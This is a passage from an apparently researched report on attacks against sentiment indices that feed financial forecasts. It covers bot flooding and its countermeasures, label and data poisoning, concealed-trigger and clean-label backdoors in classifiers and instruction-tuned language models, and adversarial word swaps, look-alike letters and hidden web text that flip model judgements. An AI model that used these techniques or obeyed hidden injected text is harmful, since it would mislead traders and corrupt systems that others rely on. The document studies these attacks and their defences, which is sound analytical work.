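A cap of one vote per account makes the attacker pay for accounts instead of posts. A new account usually needs phone verification. *Cheap online fake accounts make misinformation a 'thriving underground market', study finds* (Min, 2025) reports prices from 8 cents per verification, and the Cambridge Online Trust & Safety Index gives a typical price of around 50 cents. The attacker with five accounts could therefore add the missing 95 for less than 50 dollars or euros. On X, where a ready-made account costs about a cent, the cap adds almost nothing to the attacker's costs. The cap works better if accounts must also have some history, because such accounts cost more.

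The cap also reduces the number of genuine votes. If the 1,000 genuine posts came from 400 people whose scores still averaged +0.10, 40 false accounts would bring the index to zero. Prolific posting is common. Qureshi and Zaman's dataset contains 1.36 million tweets from 129,071 users, an average of more than ten each.

Clark, Jones and colleagues (2016), in *Vaporous Marketing*, collected about 850,000 e-cigarette tweets from a 10% sample of Twitter between 2012 and 2014. One account had 14,310 automated tweets in the sample, which a cap of one vote per account would have reduced to a single vote. But the average was 1.96 automated tweets per account, not far above the 1.44 for human ones, so a cap would have done little about the accounts that advertised only once or twice.

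Merging duplicates forces an attacker to vary false items, because near-identical copies are reduced to one. To find near-identical news stories, Kargarzadeh and colleagues turn each summary into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then compare summaries from the past 30 days. Two articles go into the same group if their summaries have a cosine similarity of at least 0.90, where 1 means the two lists point in the same direction. Articles can also be grouped through a chain of similar articles. The program keeps only the article nearest the centre of each group.

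Merging similar posts defeats simple copying, but not a botnet that uses a language model to vary its wording. On social media, an attacker could also exploit the merging by posting many slightly distorted versions of a genuine story, close enough to join its group. These would pull the group's centre towards themselves, so the program might keep a false version and discard the genuine one. Keeping the earliest post in each group, or the one from the most established account, would make this attack harder.

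### Measured effects of removing bots

Few studies make direct before-and-after comparisons, especially in finance. Most report average sentiment for bots and humans separately, and the contamination formula gives an estimate of the combined effect.

The best evidence for stocks comes from Fan and colleagues, whose bots wrote about 5% of tweets naming large British companies. With P positive and N negative tweets in a day, their index is:

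ln((1 + P) / (1 + N))

The index averaged 1.0615 for all tweets and 1.0613 for human tweets alone, a negligible difference beside its standard deviation of about 1. It averaged 0.5810 for bot tweets alone, which suggests a more negative tone. Part of that gap may come from the formula, which pulls small samples towards zero. Three positive tweets and one negative give 0.69, while 300 and 100, in the same ratio, give 1.09.

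A burst of false posts can move the index much more than the averages suggest. If a company has 600 positive and 207 negative tweets on an ordinary day, its index is 1.06. Adding the 14,668 negative bot tweets from the Barclays burst would lower it to −3.2, a fall of more than four standard deviations.

Steady contamination harms a forecast less than such bursts do. If e and b were the same every day, the index would be the genuine average shrunk and shifted by fixed amounts, and a forecasting model fitted to it could correct for this. But bots concentrate on falling stocks, as Paydarzarnaghi and Rakowski found, so a correction based on an average day will be wrong when prices drop.

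Tetik (2026), in *When bots mislead markets*, simulated heavier contamination with 1,091 financial tweets. Tetik trained the models on clean data and then ran them on streams that included bots. Distortion became critical when negative bots made up 20% of the stream or positive bots made up 40%. Tetik connects the difference to negativity bias, the tendency to give bad news more weight. The contamination formula could also explain it. If genuine tweets averaged +0.33, a post at −1 would lie twice as far from that average as a post at +1, so half as many negative posts would produce the same size of shift.

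The models' F1 score, a measure of labelling accuracy that balances missed cases against false alarms, stayed stable throughout. This makes sense because a classifier that labels a negative bot post as negative is correct. Including correctly labelled bot posts in the index can still make it misstate what real investors think.

Results from politics and public health vary widely. *Effects of Social Bots in the Iran-Debate on Twitter* (Thieltges, Papakyriakopoulos and colleagues, 2018) analysed 899,745 tweets from a 24-hour period during the protests of December 2017. The average sentiment score was −0.094 for bots and −0.049 for humans. Bots wrote only 1.1% of the tweets, so by the formula they lowered the overall average by about 0.0005. In the COVID-19 study with the VADER scores, bots averaged −0.0155 and non-bots +0.0109. Even if bots had written half the tweets, they would have moved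 the average by only about 0.013. *Social Bots' Role in the COVID-19 Pandemic Discussion on Twitter* found "remarkably similar" distributions of sentiment for bots and humans, so removing the bots would have changed little.

Automated posts had a large effect on the sentiment of e-cigarette tweets, which Clark and colleagues measured by scoring the happiness of words from 1 to 9. In 2013, automated tweets averaged 6.17 and human ones 5.84, and about 82% of the classified tweets were automated. Together they average roughly 6.11, which is 0.27 above the human figure. The human average fell by only 0.07 the following year, so anyone tracking public opinion with unfiltered data could easily have missed the change. However, the researchers identified automated tweets partly by marketing terms such as "free trial", which may exaggerate the gap because marketing language tends to be positive.

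The most dramatic published comparison is not a reliable measure of how much bot posts shift a sentiment score. *Identifying Sentiment of Hookah-Related Posts on Twitter* (Allem, Ramanujam and colleagues, 2017) reports that 59.5% of tweets were positive after the removal of marketing posts and 296,338 bot tweets, which made up 30% of the original collection. With the bot tweets put back, the share was 33.9%. But the number of positive tweets also fell, from 352,116 to 300,660, even though the larger dataset contained every tweet in the smaller one. If the original labels had stayed the same, the positive share would have been at least 39.6%, even if none of the bot tweets were positive. The scoring must therefore have differed between the two datasets, so the comparison combines the effect of the bots with a change in the labels.

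Because bot detectors make mistakes, a forecaster can also give suspected bots less weight instead of deleting them. *#IStandWithPutin versus #IStandWithUkraine* (2022) multiplied each tweet's VADER score by the estimated probability that its account was not automated. Suppose a detector gives the 1,000 genuine accounts in the earlier example a 10% chance of being bots and the 100 false ones an 80% chance. The weighted index is then about +0.076, compared with zero when every post counts equally.

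The same study found that rises in bot activity tended both to precede and to follow rises in the sentiment of the other accounts. Major events drove much of the movement, so the pattern does not prove that bots changed anyone's mood. If they did, the genuine average m itself would have shifted, and deleting or down-weighting the bots would not restore its earlier value.

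## Wrong labels and hidden triggers in training data

False posts in a day's index distort that day's average but don't damage the sentiment scorer. If they get into the training data, the scorer can learn to misjudge genuine posts too. The index can then be wrong even when every post in it is genuine, so removing bot posts won't correct it.

Training adjusts a sentiment classifier's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until its answers mostly match the labels of the training examples. A genuine complaint labelled "positive" therefore pushes the classifier towards classifying complaints as positive.

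### Where labels come from

The most careful way to label posts by sentiment is to pay people to read each one. This is slow and expensive, so researchers often use a signal the writer has already supplied. The IMDB dataset, a standard collection of 50,000 film reviews, takes its labels from the reviewers' star ratings. StockTwits lets users mark their own posts as bullish or bearish. Researchers have also used emoticons, emojis and hashtags as labels, which they call distant supervision because nobody judges the text itself.

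| Source of the label | Who or what determines it | How a poster could get a wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| Paid annotators | People the operator hires | Write something they misunderstand |
| Star ratings, bullish or bearish tags | The poster | Choose a rating that contradicts the text |
| Emoticons, emojis, hashtags | The poster | Add a symbol that contradicts the text |
| An existing classifier or language model | The operator's software | Find wording that the software misjudges |
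| Later price changes | The market | Move the price |

Researchers have used emoticons as sentiment labels since at least 2005. *Sentiment Analysis of German Twitter* (2019) describes how Jonathon Read collected 766,000 posts with smiling or frowning faces from Usenet, an early network of discussion forums, and trained classifiers on 22,000 of them. The classifiers predicted the emoticon labels of the remaining posts with up to 70% accuracy but did little better than chance on film reviews and news articles.

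Alec Go and colleagues applied the method to Twitter in 2009. As *A Heterogeneous Graphical Model to Understand User-Level Sentiments in Social Media* (2019) explains, they labelled each tweet by its emoticon and then deleted the emoticon, so that the classifier had to learn from the words. They also deleted the search term, such as a company's name, to stop the classifier from treating the name as good or bad. Their classifiers reached more than 80% accuracy.

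Felbo, Mislove and colleagues (2017) then applied the method on a much larger scale. In *Using millions of emoji occurrences to learn any-domain representations for detecting sentiment*, they trained a model to predict which of 64 common emojis appeared in each of 1.246 billion tweets, too many to check by hand. After further training, the model achieved the best results of the time on eight tests of sentiment, emotion and sarcasm. Emoji labels are still used for languages with little human-labelled text. For example, *Language-Independent Sentiment Labelling with Distant Supervision* (2025) applies them to tweets in English and two southern African languages, Sepedi and Setswana.

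Emoticon labels are often wrong even without an attack. *The emojification of sentiment on social media* (2021) compared them with human labels. Many of the disagreements involved mildly positive or negative tweets that people had labelled neutral. The mislabelled tweets contained much the same emoticons as the correctly labelled ones, which the study attributes to irony. Dropping a few ambiguous emoticons from the list therefore can't remove the errors.

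Hashtags can be unreliable labels for sentiment. *On the Challenges of Sentiment Analysis for Dynamic Events* (2017) examined tweets about the 2016 US presidential election and found that only 43% of those with #Imwithher, a slogan of Hillary Clinton's supporters, were positive about her. Another 27% used it sarcastically. A program that labelled every tweet with the hashtag as pro-Clinton would have mislabelled 57% of them.

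### How a poster can exploit automatic labels

If the emoticon determines the label, anyone who posts can choose their post's label. Suppose the GameStop investor had written, "Horrible day for $GME. Still not selling. :)" Go and colleagues' method would label the post positive and delete the smile, leaving "horrible" in a positive example. The investor may have meant the smile sincerely, but an attacker could deliberately write many such posts to mislabel training data without editing the dataset directly.

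The 2025 method for Sepedi and Setswana has another weakness. It sorts tweets with emojis into negative, neutral and positive groups, lists the words in each group, and removes any word that occurs in more than one list. It then labels each tweet without emojis by the list that contains the most of its words. If a program follows the removal rule literally, a single tweet that pairs "terrible" with a smiling emoji removes "terrible" from the negative list, and the word no longer counts when the program labels tweets without emojis. Sarcastic tweets probably remove some words this way already. Removing a word only when it is common in more than one group would largely solve the problem.

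Wrong labels can also enter training data through user feedback. *Tweet Moodifier* (2019) describes an application that shows Twitter users the mood of their feeds, using Go and colleagues' classifier through a public service. The paper raises the possibility of retraining the classifier on labels that users have corrected. Honest corrections would improve it, but a group of users could also deliberately change correct labels to wrong ones.

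Attackers have already corrupted systems outside finance through feedback and conversation. In *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models*, Wallace, Zhao and colleagues (2020) cite crude poisoning attacks on Gmail's spam filter and Microsoft's chatbot Tay. They note that operators often do not inspect training data by hand, particularly when it comes from users' clicks or text copied from the web.

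### Lowering accuracy in general

The least targeted attacks try to make a classifier less accurate overall. The attacker adds training examples that shift the boundary between positive and negative to the wrong place, and measures success by how far accuracy falls on clean test data.

Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, tested data poisoning on a sentiment classifier trained on 25,000 IMDB reviews. The classifier recorded only which of 89,527 words each review contained and gave each word a positive or negative weight. Adding 750 poisoned examples, equal to 3% of the original training set, raised the error rate from 12% to 23%.

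The researchers chose the examples with a program that repeatedly found the example the current model would get most badly wrong, added it to the poison, and updated the model. Each example also had to pass a filter that discarded anything too far from the typical review with the same label. The filter was stronger than any real one because it used the true average of each class, which an operator with only contaminated data cannot know.

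The same filter protected two image datasets much better. Even when the researchers added poison equal to 30% of the original data, the error rate stayed at or below 4%. Reviews are harder to protect because most of their words have little to do with sentiment. An attacker can combine these words in a great many ways without making an example unusual enough for the filter to remove.

The researchers tried ordinary label flipping by adding copies of real reviews with the opposite labels, but accuracy hardly fell. Thousands of correctly labelled reviews with similar words probably outweighed each false copy. An attacker who only adds smiley faces to random complaints would therefore probably have little effect, especially since classifiers tolerate a good deal of random label noise.

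The successful attack also assumes that the attacker knows the training method and all of the clean data, and can set the label of every added example. The poison consists of lists of words, which someone would still have to turn into believable posts. But the theoretical limit on the damage was well above what the attack achieved, so a better attack may exist.

Such errors would mainly weaken a sentiment index's signal. If a classifier mislabels a share q of posts, equally often in each direction, an index of positive minus negative posts shrinks to 1 − 2q times its true value. A true index of +0.10 falls to +0.076 at the original error rate of 12% and to +0.054 at 23%. A program that buys above +0.05 would still buy at the higher rate, but only just. As with steady contamination, a forecasting model could correct for a constant error rate.

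The experiment closest to someone posting on Twitter is by Newell, Potharaju and colleagues (2014), in *On the Practicality of Integrity Attacks on Document-Level Sentiment Analysis*. Earlier attacks had used artificial or already processed data, borrowed from problems such as spam filtering and handwriting recognition. Newell and colleagues instead assumed that the victim would clean the text, label it and convert it into features, the quantities a classifier learns from, before training. Poison planned as a list of numbers can lose much of its effect during these steps. For instance, the victim may delete an unusual word while cleaning the text, or give the text the opposite label to the one the attacker wanted.

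They adapted existing attacks to survive this treatment and demonstrated them on two Twitter datasets and one Android dataset. This removes the common objection that normal data preparation would neutralise the poison. The result is weaker evidence about today's systems because the work predates BERT and later language models.

Steinhardt and colleagues took two ideas from Newell and colleagues. One is the rule that an attack on text must consist of real words, each either present or absent, because a post can't contain a fraction of a word. The other is a defence that accepts a document only if every word in it is on an approved list. That list would be hard to maintain for a forum like r/WallStreetBets, where slang changes constantly.

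Attacks on general accuracy are the easiest to notice if the operator has a trustworthy test set. A test set of posts labeled by their emoticons may not be trustworthy, because it may also contain the attacker's posts with misleading smiles. The poisoned classifier can then score well by repeating the attacker's wrong labels.

### Changing predictions about one target

An attacker who wants to profit from a particular stock only needs to change how the classifier scores posts about that company. This is easier with small companies, because fewer posts mention them and so fewer poisoned posts are needed.

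Take a simple classifier that learns from equal numbers of positive and negative posts and gives each word the weight:

weight = ln((p + 1) / (n + 1))

The classifier gives each word a weight of ln((p + 1)/(n + 1)), where p is the number of positive training posts that contain the word and n is the number of negative ones. If a small company's cashtag appears in ten of each, its weight is zero, as it should be. Adding fifty false posts that contain the cashtag and are labeled positive raises the weight to ln(61/11), or about 1.71. The cashtag alone then multiplies the odds that a post is positive by about 5.5. If the classifier used to give a complaint containing the cashtag a 30% chance of being positive, it now gives it a 70% chance. For a famous company with 5,000 posts of each kind, the same fifty posts raise the odds by only 1%.

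Deleting the search term, as Go and colleagues do, would block this simple version, as long as the program also deletes the term from the posts it scores later. The names of the company's products and executives would remain.

An attacker can also target a single text. Enneifer, Baccini and colleagues (2025), in *The perils of stealthy data poisoning attacks in misogynistic content moderation*, studied an attacker who wants a moderation system to overlook a particular abusive comment. They searched the existing training data for "opponents", examples that push the classifier away from the right answer on that comment, and added them to the training set again, either unchanged or reworded.

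The classifier learns to give more weight to evidence that was already misleading it. No word or phrase links the poisoned examples to the chosen comment, so a search for the comment's wording wouldn't find them. Enneifer and colleagues measured whether the comment was misclassified, how many added examples this took, and how well the classifier still classified everything else. On two datasets, a small share of added examples could be enough, and other predictions hardly changed. The attack also worked on models other than the one used to design it.

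The equivalent attack in finance would use poisoned training data to make a classifier misjudge one announcement. Like the false Associated Press tweet, this would mainly threaten programs that trade on single headlines. The attacker would also have to know the announcement's wording long before publication.

### Poison that never names its target

Wallace and colleagues showed that searching the training data for a company's name can fail to find the poisoned examples that inflate its sentiment scores. An operator who notices strangely positive scores for one company would probably start with that search.

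The researchers trained RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, on 67,439 labelled phrases and sentences from film reviews. They wanted the classifier to label any sentence containing a chosen phrase as positive. The phrases included the title of the James Bond film *No Time to Die*. To measure success, they replaced the subject of 100 negative sentences with the chosen phrase and counted how many the poisoned classifier labelled positive.

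In the open version of the attack, the added examples were negative sentences about the film labelled "positive". Fifty of them, or 0.07% of the training data, were enough for a 100% success rate. In the concealed version, no added example shared even a fragment of a word with the film's title, and fifty examples produced a 49% success rate. A clean classifier would probably have got about five of the 100 sentences wrong anyway, judging by its general accuracy of 94.8%. In all these experiments, accuracy on ordinary sentences fell by at most 0.1 percentage points.

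Making the concealed examples is a problem with two levels, because the attacker chooses the poison but cares about the model that someone else will later train on it. If P is the set of poisoned examples and θ(P) is the model that results from training on the clean data plus P, the attacker wants to find:

the P that minimises L(θ(P))

L is a measure of error that is low when the model makes the mistake the attacker wants. Solving this exactly would mean training a new model for every candidate P, so Wallace and colleagues instead estimated the effect from one simulated training step. Starting from the open examples, their program replaced words one at a time, favouring replacements estimated to lower L, until no words from the title remained. They averaged the estimates over several models so that the poison would also work on a model whose parameters they had never seen.

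The results often read like broken English. A human reader would notice "J flows brilliant is great", for example, on its own, but perhaps not among thousands of hastily written posts.

The poison works without the film's title because all the words in a neural network share parameters, so training on one sentence changes the output for others. Wallace and colleagues found that the effect was only partly explained by similarity between the poisoned sentences and sentences about the film in the numbers the model uses to represent them. Before poisoning, many of the poisoned sentences were further from the film sentences than ordinary training examples were.

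This kind of attack suits a sentiment index particularly well, because real users trigger it whenever they name the company. Suppose a company gets 550 positive and 450 negative posts a day, for an index of +0.10. If a poisoned classifier labelled 49% of the negative posts positive, the index would rise to about +0.54. Reaching the same figure by flooding the index with positive posts would take about 960 extra posts a day. This calculation assumes that the 49% success rate, which comes from film reviews, would carry over to posts about shares, which nobody has shown.

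Wallace and colleagues also tried the attack on a text-generating model that they trained on about 50,000 Reddit comments. They wanted the model to continue the words "Apple iPhone" with something negative, which was harder than changing a classifier's prediction. With 150 concealed examples, people judged nearly 20% of 100 continuations to be negative.

In 2023, Alexander Wan, Eric Wallace and colleagues applied the idea to general-purpose language models in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*. Instruction tuning trains a model on requests paired with answers, covering many tasks, and the public can contribute to some of the datasets. As few as 100 poisoned examples could make the models treat a chosen phrase as negative across many tasks they hadn't been trained on. Larger models were more vulnerable.

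The models in that experiment are long out of date, so the figure of 100 is weak evidence about current ones. The experiment's lasting contribution was to show that poisoning could also affect tasks that were not in the training data. It also suggested that larger models are no better protected, which fits a later finding by Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to poison models of very different sizes.

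These phrase attacks all need, or at least work best with, wrong labels or answers chosen by the attacker. Wallace and colleagues also assumed that the attacker knows something about the victim's dataset and type of model. The attack would largely fail if people labelled the data, because they would mark "lacks focus" as negative. But if the labels came from emoticons, the poster could supply the label by choosing the emoticon.

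### Planting a backdoor with false labels

A backdoor usually has a trigger that ordinary users wouldn't write by chance, such as a rare word or an odd phrase. The attacker puts the trigger into some training examples, all with the same target label. The classifier learns that the trigger predicts this label and later gives it to any post containing the trigger.

False labels make it easy for a model to learn to associate a trigger with a sentiment. If a furious complaint contains the trigger and is labeled "positive", nothing else in the text can explain the label. Across a few dozen such examples, the trigger becomes the best predictor of the label.

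*A Compound Data Poisoning Technique with Significant Adversarial Effects* (2024), from Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, describes an attack on sentiment classifiers that succeeded in about 90% of attempts with only 0.5% of the original training set poisoned. The researchers flipped the labels of some training examples and inserted a short piece of text chosen to have a strong effect while being hard to detect. The classifiers were built on transformers, the type of neural network behind BERT and large language models.

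In a training set of 10,000 posts, 0.5% is 50 posts. In one the size of Wagner and Metzler's filtered Reddit collection, it would be about 20,800 posts. Someone who can edit the dataset itself could easily reach either number, but someone who can only post would find it hard to reach the larger one.

A backdoor with an artificial trigger is less useful against a sentiment index than one would expect from its success rate. The trigger affects only how posts containing it are classified, and nearly all of these will be the attacker's own. An attacker who wants more positive posts in the index can write positive posts instead. The trigger becomes useful if the posts need to look harmless to human readers or to a filter, or if the attacker can get other people to repeat it, for example as part of a slogan. It is better suited to attacking moderation systems, where an attacker wants to publish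 text that the classifier would otherwise block.

### Backdoors with correct labels

An attacker who cannot control labels can put the trigger into examples that already deserve the target label, such as genuinely positive texts when the target is "positive". Human annotators would label these texts correctly, so a check for wrong labels would find none. However, the classifier can already predict the label from the cheerful words, so it is unlikely to learn much from the trigger.

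Kirci and Gursoy (2025), in *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification*, reduced this difficulty by choosing which examples to poison. They trained a classifier on the same data, then looked for examples that had the target label but that the classifier rated least likely to have it, such as a positive review it classified as negative. The words in such a review are a poor guide to its label, so a classifier trained on it is more likely to rely on the trigger.

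They compared this method with random selection, using four kinds of trigger, three datasets and four types of model. The datasets were IMDB, SST2 (single sentences from film reviews) and a set of comments labelled hateful or clean. The attack success rate was the share of test examples from outside the target class that the model gave the target label once the trigger was added. With 2% of the training data poisoned, this rate averaged 42% with random selection and 68% with their method. Selecting examples only because their classifier was unsure about them gave averages of 53% to 55%.

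The table below gives the success rates for BERT, with random selection first and careful selection second.

| Trigger | IMDB reviews | SST2 sentences | Hateful or clean comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| An added sentence | 10% → 62% | 76% → 74% | 0% → 100% |
| An added rare word | 6.5% → 94% | 93% → 99.5% | 96% → 97% |
| Biblical style | 82% → 99% | 28% → 31% | 0% → 21% |
| A fixed sentence structure | 41% → 95% | 36% → 55% | 36% → 36% |

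The advantage of careful selection is probably somewhat smaller than the averages suggest. In six of the 48 comparisons, random selection had a success rate of exactly zero, and the classifier's clean accuracy was always either 86.0% or 49.9%. This repetition suggests that training had failed and the classifier was giving every text the same label. Careful selection had one such failure. Without these seven comparisons, the average success rate is about 49% for random selection and 69% for careful selection, so the gain falls from roughly 26 percentage points to 21. The gain also depends on the model. For the LSTM, an older kind of network that Kirci and Gursoy trained from scratch, careful selection raised the average only from 58% to 61%.

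Kirci and Gursoy then varied the share of poisoned training data from 0.5% to 10%, using careful selection and the biblical style as the trigger. On IMDB, the attack succeeded almost every time once the share reached 1% to 2% (about 225 to 450 reviews). On the hateful and clean comments, the success rate rose from zero at 0.5% (about 39 comments) to 60% at 10% (about 770). Gains on both the comments and the SST2 sentences levelled off beyond 5%. Clean accuracy stayed around 90% on all three datasets, whatever the share.

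The curves for short texts are probably the better guide to social media. IMDB reviews average 234 words, while the SST2 sentences and the comments average 18 or 19, closer to the length of a tweet. Length matters when the trigger is a biblical style, because a short post can show much less of the style than a long review. But the comparison doesn't isolate length, because the datasets also differ in size and subject. A rare word is just as recognisable in a short text, and at 2% it worked on BERT in nearly every attempt for both short-text datasets.

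If the attack works with correct labels, an ordinary poster doesn't need to control the labeling, but other obstacles remain. Kirci and Gursoy assume that the attacker can read the whole training set and insert triggers into chosen examples. Someone on Reddit can't edit other people's posts and usually doesn't know which ones an operator has kept. But the attacker doesn't need the operator's exact model. On IMDB, examples chosen with BERT gave a 90% success rate against RoBERTa, compared with 5% for examples chosen with an LSTM. A poster could train a similar classifier on public data and write new posts that are hard for it to classify, but Kirci and Gursoy did not test this.

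Wagner and Metzler's scoring method would allow a language model to label posts in place of emoticons, which would make it much harder for a poster to attach a false label. It would not stop posts that contain a trigger but are sincerely worded and correctly labelled, because the language model would label them correctly too.

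## Slightly altered posts that change a prediction

An attacker can change a model's output without touching its training data. The model takes in new posts every day, and altering one of them is sometimes enough to turn a predicted rise into a predicted fall. This is input contamination, like flooding an index with negative posts, but it is much harder to see. The attacks below change a word or a few letters in genuine text, unlike those in *Fake News, Real Crashes* (2026), which use wholly invented news.

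### One changed word in a quoted tweet

Twitter users can't edit each other's tweets, but they can quote a tweet and change the wording in their copy. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *A Word is Worth A Thousand Dollars*, used this to attack models that predict share prices. One tweet in their data announced that the mining company BHP would split off some of its assets, with "details expected to be filled in on Tuesday". Their copy replaced "filled" with "exercised". The model predicted a rise in BHP's shares from the original tweet and a fall once the copy was added.

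Copying a real tweet helps the attacker get past filters. The copy has the right cashtag and subject, and it usually makes no false claim that a moderator would notice.

The attacker's program has to decide which of the day's tweets to copy, which word to change and which synonym to use. If C is the set of real tweets the model reads, C′ the set of altered copies and P the past prices, the program looks for:

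the C′ that minimises L(C ∪ C′, P), with at most b tweets copied and at most w words changed in each

As before, L is an error measure that is low when the attack succeeds. The symbol ∪ means that the copies are added to the real tweets rather than replacing them. In the main experiment b and w were both 1, so the attacker added one tweet with one changed word. The program could add tweets only on the day of the attack because an attacker cannot backdate a tweet.

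Testing every combination of tweet, word and synonym would take too long, so Xie and colleagues let each yes-or-no choice take a value between 0 and 1, such as 0.3. They used the model's gradients, which measure how much a tiny change in the input would change the output, to push these values in the most damaging direction. They then rounded each value to yes or no. One version of the search adjusted the tweet, word and synonym choices together, and another alternated between them.

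The dataset had 10,824 instances covering 88 stocks in 2014 and 2015. Each instance was one stock on one day, with its tweets and past prices. The researchers trained three neural networks, Stocknet, FinGRU and FinLSTM, on 9,416 instances and kept the other 1,408 for testing. They defined the attack success rate as the share of initially correct predictions that the attack made wrong.

| Model | Random change | Joint search | Alternating search |
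|---|---|---|---|
| Stocknet | 4.5% | 16.8% | 11.8% |
| FinGRU | 5.1% | 16.4% | 14.1% |
| FinLSTM | 11.9% | 16.5% | 19.7% |

Copying more tweets or changing more words raised these rates only slightly. Deleting a word had success rates of 10% to 12%, lower than replacing one, and on FinLSTM it did no better than a random deletion.

Xie and colleagues also simulated an investor who starts with $10,000, buys the stocks that Stocknet expects to rise, and sells them a day later. After about two years, the portfolio had fallen to 75% of its starting value without the attack and to 43% with it. The additional $3,200 loss built up over many attacked predictions, so it doesn't measure the effect of a single tweet.

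IBM Research's *Manipulating stock prices with an adversarial tweet* has a misleading title. Dakuo Wang, one of the researchers, told the University of Illinois (2022) that the attack changes traders' predictions and profits but does not manipulate the share price.

### Weak points of the tweet experiment

The researchers attacked only predictions that were already correct. A real attacker can't do this, because nobody knows which predictions are correct until the next day. The best models in the paper were about 60% accurate. If an attack flips 16.8% of only the correct predictions, accuracy falls to about 50%. If it also flips wrong predictions at the same rate, those become correct, and accuracy falls only to about 57%. The same hindsight probably inflates the simulated trading loss.

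The attack also needs the model's gradients, so the attacker must have a copy of the model. Wang said in the IBM article that an attacker needs no access to an investor's model or data, but the experiment doesn't show this, and the paper leaves attacks without such access to future work. An attacker could build a similar model and hope that the same tweets fool the real one, but the researchers did not test this.

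Editing the original tweet worked much better than adding an altered copy, but an ordinary user can only add a copy. The test conditions also favoured the attacker. The dataset has 57,533 tweets, which is less than one per stock per day. If a stock has one real tweet on a given day, an altered copy makes up half of that day's tweets about it. The same copy would have much less influence on a model that reads hundreds of posts about each stock.

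The experiment did not include an unaltered quote of the same tweet for comparison, so it is unclear how many predictions changed because of the new word and how many changed because the model received the same message twice. Merging near-identical posts, as Kargarzadeh and colleagues do with news, would probably remove either the original tweet or the altered quote.

The paper argues that human readers would be unlikely to notice the changes, but it doesn't report testing this with readers. Several of its examples are odd enough to attract attention, such as "Mover and Shakers" becoming "Shoulder and Shakers" and "Top Buy Stocks" becoming "Top unsettled Stocks". Many of the supposedly genuine tweets are adverts or lists of unrelated cashtags, much like the spam that Cresci and colleagues studied.

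The experiment showed that a forecasting model could depend on a word that no investor would care about. It is mainly of historical interest, because it tested small academic models from before trading systems used large language models.

### Fooling the sentiment scorer

Many systems score each post's sentiment before forecasting, so an attacker can target the score instead of the forecast. Word lists are the easiest target because anyone can look up which words count. In the GameStop example, "horrible" was the only word that appears on VADER's list, and replacing it with an equally negative word that isn't on the list would raise the score from −0.54 to zero. *Sentiment Spin* (2023) automated such rewriting with GPT-3, an early large language model. The rewrites fooled word-list methods on nearly 99% of the negative sentences in a standard collection of financial news.

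Trained classifiers are harder to fool by hand, but an attacker may be able to fool them without their gradients. Enhos, Wein and Alfeld (2025), in *Minimizing Queries, Maximizing Impact*, built a dictionary of word swaps that had often changed a classifier's label on film reviews. Replacing "brilliant" with "brainy", for example, tends to turn a positive label negative. To attack a new review, their program tried the most promising swaps until the label changed, then undid any that weren't needed. It succeeded on 99.7% of reviews, with only about 27 queries to the classifier per review. With a dictionary built from a different but similar model, it still succeeded on 99.3%.

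The changes mostly preserved the meaning. Five English teachers each read 100 altered texts and on average gave 95.6 of them the original sentiment label, though they often found the wording clunky. The classifier was fairly weak, a version of BERT that had learned the task from only 1,000 reviews. The attack changed about 5% of the words, or roughly a dozen in an average IMDB review. At that rate, a tweet has room for only one or two changes, and Enhos and colleagues warn that slang, emojis and hashtags could make their dictionary less effective.

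Finance-specific classifiers have similar weaknesses. *Battle of Transformers* (Leippold and Turetken, 2024) used GPT-4o to rewrite financial sentences so that classifiers mislabelled them. *Semantics-Preserving Adversarial Attacks on Event-Driven Stock Prediction Models* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a 93.4% success rate with fluent rewrites against financial language models such as FinBERT.

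Cioboata and Bildea (2026), in *Evaluating Semantic Insensitivity in Financial Sentiment Analysis*, tested the opposite failure, in which the label stays the same when it should change. They reversed the meaning of financial sentences by swapping terms such as "profit" and "loss", and FinBERT kept its original label in 90.85% of eligible cases. Because this rate measures a different failure, it isn't comparable with the 93.4%. It also covers only sentences that name a company or market and give a number, which excludes most casual posts. But the result suggests that FinBERT can misread honest news of a loss without any attack.

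Disguising a post, like planting a hidden trigger, is often unnecessary on social media because an attacker can just write a positive post. Disguise is more useful to a writer who has to tell human readers one thing but wants the software to record another, such as a company that must announce a loss.

### Look-alike letters and hidden text

Rizvani, Apruzzese and Laskov (2026), in *Adversarial News and Lost Profits*, tested changes that human readers can't see. They altered news headlines, not posts, and measured the effect on a complete simulated trading system. The system started with $1 million and traded ten large US stocks from February 2024 to April 2025. It combined a price forecast with FinBERT's sentiment scores, averaged over seven days. Without an attack it returned 19.2%, compared with 7.9% for a version that used prices alone.

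The first attack replaced Latin letters in a company's name with Cyrillic letters that look the same. The system then failed to link 99.1% of the altered headlines to the right company, so their sentiment didn't count. The second attack added the words "losses and layoffs" to the headline in the web page's code, with an instruction not to display them. Readers saw the normal headline, but FinBERT also read the hidden words. This reversed the sentiment of 65.6% of headlines.

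In each run, the attacker altered one stock's headlines on one day. The researchers repeated the simulation for every stock and every day with at least one headline. The table gives the change in total return, in percentage points.

| Attack | Average change | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Look-alike letters | −3.67 | −17.70 |
| Hidden text | −3.18 | −17.70 |

The much-quoted fall of 17.7 points was the worst result in thousands of runs, and came from altering Tesla's headlines on 28 February 2024. The attack would have cut the total return over 14 months from 19.2% to about 1.5%, but the paper's abstract describes this as a fall in annual returns, and the survey *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) repeats the mistake. Some attacks helped the victim. Altering Nvidia's headlines the next day with look-alike letters raised the return by 4.58 points.

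Even on average, hiding one stock's headlines for one day removed almost a third of the roughly 11.3 points that news sentiment added to the return over the whole 14 months. The lost information is unlikely to have been worth that much. More likely, one changed trade alters how much money is available for the next, and the differences build up. The dates fit this explanation, since the worst and best cases both fall in the first month, when a change has the most time to spread. Both attacks also produced exactly the same worst case, although one hid the news and the other reversed it.

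A comparison with harmless changes, such as removing a random headline, would show how much of the loss is due to this sensitivity. Xie and colleagues included a random comparison, but Rizvani and colleagues did not report one. Still, losses greatly outweighed gains, so the attacks did more than add noise.

The damage depended heavily on the language model. The next table gives the share of headlines that each model linked to the right company, before and after the letters changed, and the share of headlines whose sentiment the hidden text reversed.

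| Model | Right company, original letters | Right company, look-alike letters | Sentiment reversed by hidden text |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 96.7% | 88.4% | 40.0% |
| GPT-5 | 94.5% | 50.0% | 43.0% |
| FinGPT | 93.2% | 12.8% | 84.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 91.3% | 12.1% | 86.0% |
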